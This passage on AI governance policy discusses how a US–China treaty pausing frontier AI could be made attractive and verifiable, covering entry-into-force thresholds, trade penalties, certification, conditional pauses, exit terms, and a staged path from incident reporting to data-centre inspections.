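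A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection. The project put a covert programme's chance of success in the scenario below 10%, but the reader argued that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its programme failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is plausible if the deal slows the leader more than the follower, but less so if it slows both about equally.

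Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would stop the response window from shrinking, since it shrinks only because compute grows. The drawbacks are that better software could leak to secret projects, and that larger models which reason in readable text may be easier to control than smaller ones that don't. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's authors, defends growth in compute under a deal, provided that governments prepare for the deal to break down. If the aim is only to keep rivals in the agreement, the case for freezing chips is stronger.

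### Making it safe to join and costly to stay out

A treaty can protect countries from restraining themselves alone if it binds nobody until enough of them have joined. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of emissions. An AI treaty could wait for the United States and China by name, or for countries that together host at least 90% of the capacity of the largest machines, which at 2025 shares would have to include both. Either government could then ratify without the risk of openly pausing alone.

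The main objection is that such a clause gives every essential country a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. It is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The clause also does nothing to stop a country from joining and then cheating.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals made it costly to stay out by banning trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, and later trade in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. Members also created a fund in 1990 to pay for the transition in developing countries, and China and India joined over the next two years. Every UN member eventually joined. Barrett regards the trade measures as central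 to its success because they made joining worthwhile for each country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also cites a review that found treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce their terms.

An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and AI services with countries that don't join. The United States already restricts much of this trade with China, so a promise to relax existing controls would probably influence China more than a threat of new ones. Both would have less influence as China builds its own chips. The United States would feel pressure only if Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, and they depend on it for their defence. A government might also accept the lost trade if it expected a decisive lead in AI, an incentive that refrigerant makers did not have under the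 Montreal Protocol.

William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs held a large club together when the carbon price was moderate, but even the highest tariffs didn't bring everyone in when the price was very high. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, a country gained 4 points by leaving the deep treaty, even after its loss of standing, so a tariff that took away more than 4 points would have kept all ten in.

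The EU's carbon border charge, which took full effect in January 2026, is the closest existing measure to Nordhaus's tariff, although it covers only certain goods. China has criticised the charge but has also extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. An AI club would have less influence because the United States and China already use tariffs against each other in other disputes, and few countries could afford to tax trade with both. Nordhaus's tariff also punishes countries that openly refuse to join, but the greater danger is that the United States or China would join and cheat secretly.

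Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government enforced common standards on its AI industry, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Aviation has a similar system. In 2021 the US regulator downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation authority, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained its previous rating in 2023.

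Certification would suit the United States and China better than an inspectorate because their own regulators would still deal with their companies. But each would have to let outsiders judge its regulator, and the certifying body would find it hard to fail the country that supplied most of the world's chips or AI models. The proposal also excludes military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that if both leading powers adopted the scheme, others would have a strong reason to follow. Certification is therefore more likely to extend an agreement between the two to other countries than to bring the two to agree.

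### Offering access and reassurance

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer computing power or access to frontier models. Smaller countries would probably welcome this, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion that leading powers might also like it as a way to gain customers. Advanced chips would probably attract Beijing most, but they are what Washington least wants to supply.

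Sharing a technology can also spread its dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI suppliers could reduce this risk by renting out computing power in monitored data centres instead of shipping chips, since they could cut off a customer that broke the rules. But China would value this access less if the United States could cut it off.

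A promise to share power after a race could in principle remove the temptation to cheat. If the winner in Gan's example had to leave the loser a quarter of the control, the payoff from a breakout would fall from 3.2 to 2.4, just below the 2.5 from a joint pause. But a country that had just broken the pause would then have to keep its promise to share.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could, on its own and without a treaty, make a believable promise not to use advanced AI to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it could. The promise would be meant to give rivals less reason to attack first. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

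They identify two problems. The benefits of breaking the promise might grow until costs that look serious today, such as a damaged reputation, no longer matter. A country's intentions can also change when its leaders change or when it experiences overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. The most convincing measures would therefore make it difficult or impossible to attack other countries' sovereignty, but several of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

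Reassurance may still help, because Beijing can't be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it. Slightly more confidence might be enough to keep China from taking drastic action. Washington could take reassuring steps without waiting for Beijing's agreement, although the next president could reverse many of them.

### Pauses with a trigger and a way out

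Governments may find it easier to promise a pause that begins only if something goes wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" of this kind. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but national AI safety institutes would examine the models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and an international body might carry out some inspections.

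Such a treaty requires little of governments until a test finds a danger, which makes it much easier to sign than the ban on frontier training in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But it postpones the hardest decision, because the models most likely to fail a test may also be the most valuable in the race. A government would then have the strongest reason to ignore a bad result just when the treaty required it to act. Security concerns might also keep each institute from examining other countries' most sensitive models. The United States would then have to trust a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa.

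If a treaty requires only the developer that reports a danger to pause, it discourages reporting. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop related work too. All of them could resume once they had adequate safeguards. A treaty could apply the same rule to countries, so that a country wouldn't fall behind its rivals by reporting a bad result.

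The trigger has to be clear enough that a reluctant government can't dispute whether it has been met. A model that answers biology questions well, for example, may or may not help an amateur make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from the evidence that would convince policymakers, for instance to a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take time, and both governments would have to agree on its design before either knew the result.

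Countries will also want to know how a pause ends. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified what its members had to achieve before the whole treaty could end. Most of them only set rules for a country that wanted to leave early. Finke then rated seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute:

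- A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Developers could also spend the time preparing to race on the day it expired.
- Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI is the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.
- A period without AI accidents is easy to check but is only weak evidence about more powerful systems, and somebody who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

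Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this right mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

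Leaving with notice is much less dangerous than a secret breakout. In Gan's example, a country that left openly would get 1.0 points from the race that followed instead of 3.2, so it would have little reason to leave unless its circumstances had changed. The five-year term is harder to reconcile with Gan's clock, which could run out long before the organisation finished its work. Because the agreement would end unless the members extended it, a country that wanted to resume racing could wait out the five years and reject every proposal. Yearly reviews of compute growth and detection times would help with the clock, but only a rule that continued the limits by default would remove the advantage of waiting.

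### From incident reports to inspectors

The two governments can't start with a pause today, partly because the equipment to verify one isn't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that pausing training now would probably mean shutting down data centres. A more realistic sequence would begin with measures that are useful even if the next step never happens.

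| Step | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| 1. Report serious AI incidents to each other | An agreed list of incidents and a deadline, and national rules that make companies tell their own governments |
| 2. Exchange yearly summaries of safety tests | Common definitions of which models count and what a test involves |
| 3. Publish audited figures on how developers use their compute | Agreed categories of use, and auditors whom the developers don't control |
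| 4. Register advanced chips and try out monitoring equipment together | Confidence that the equipment reveals no military or commercial secrets |
| 5. Admit inspectors to declared data centres | Successful trials, legal authority in both countries, and an agreed response to violations |

Incident reporting comes first because the two countries already have a channel for it. They could also start with a narrow military subject. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, so traditional arms control offers few opportunities for agreement.

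Test summaries would give each side practice in asking and answering awkward questions. If one country left out an incident that the other already knew about, both would learn something about how much to trust the reports before they attempted anything more demanding.

Audited compute figures would be the first check on what developers are doing between releases. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research needs them, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a developer could use unmonitored chips to break the rules. A company might report, for example, that it uses 64% of its compute to develop more capable models and 19% to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes then capping the share for capability research at 15%. Larsen and Dean, who support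 Plan A, roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up a lasting regime. A cap on American companies alone would shorten their lead over Chinese ones.

The drawback of this order is that AI will keep improving while the two governments build trust. They could save time by working on several steps at once. For example, each country could start its own chip register now, as Barnett recommends, and share it later.

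Inspections need the most preparation. Washington and Beijing might accept them more easily if each country received the same number of visits and people from third countries led the team. Before relying on the inspectors, the two countries could let each other's engineers try to hide a training run in a test facility. If the engineers succeeded, neither government should accept a limit that depended on the same inspection equipment.

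Both governments would also need to decide in advance how they would respond if inspectors found a violation. A country that had to reassemble its research teams and negotiate with its companies before restarting would lose some of the time it had to respond. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in restarting causes support for the pause to end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.
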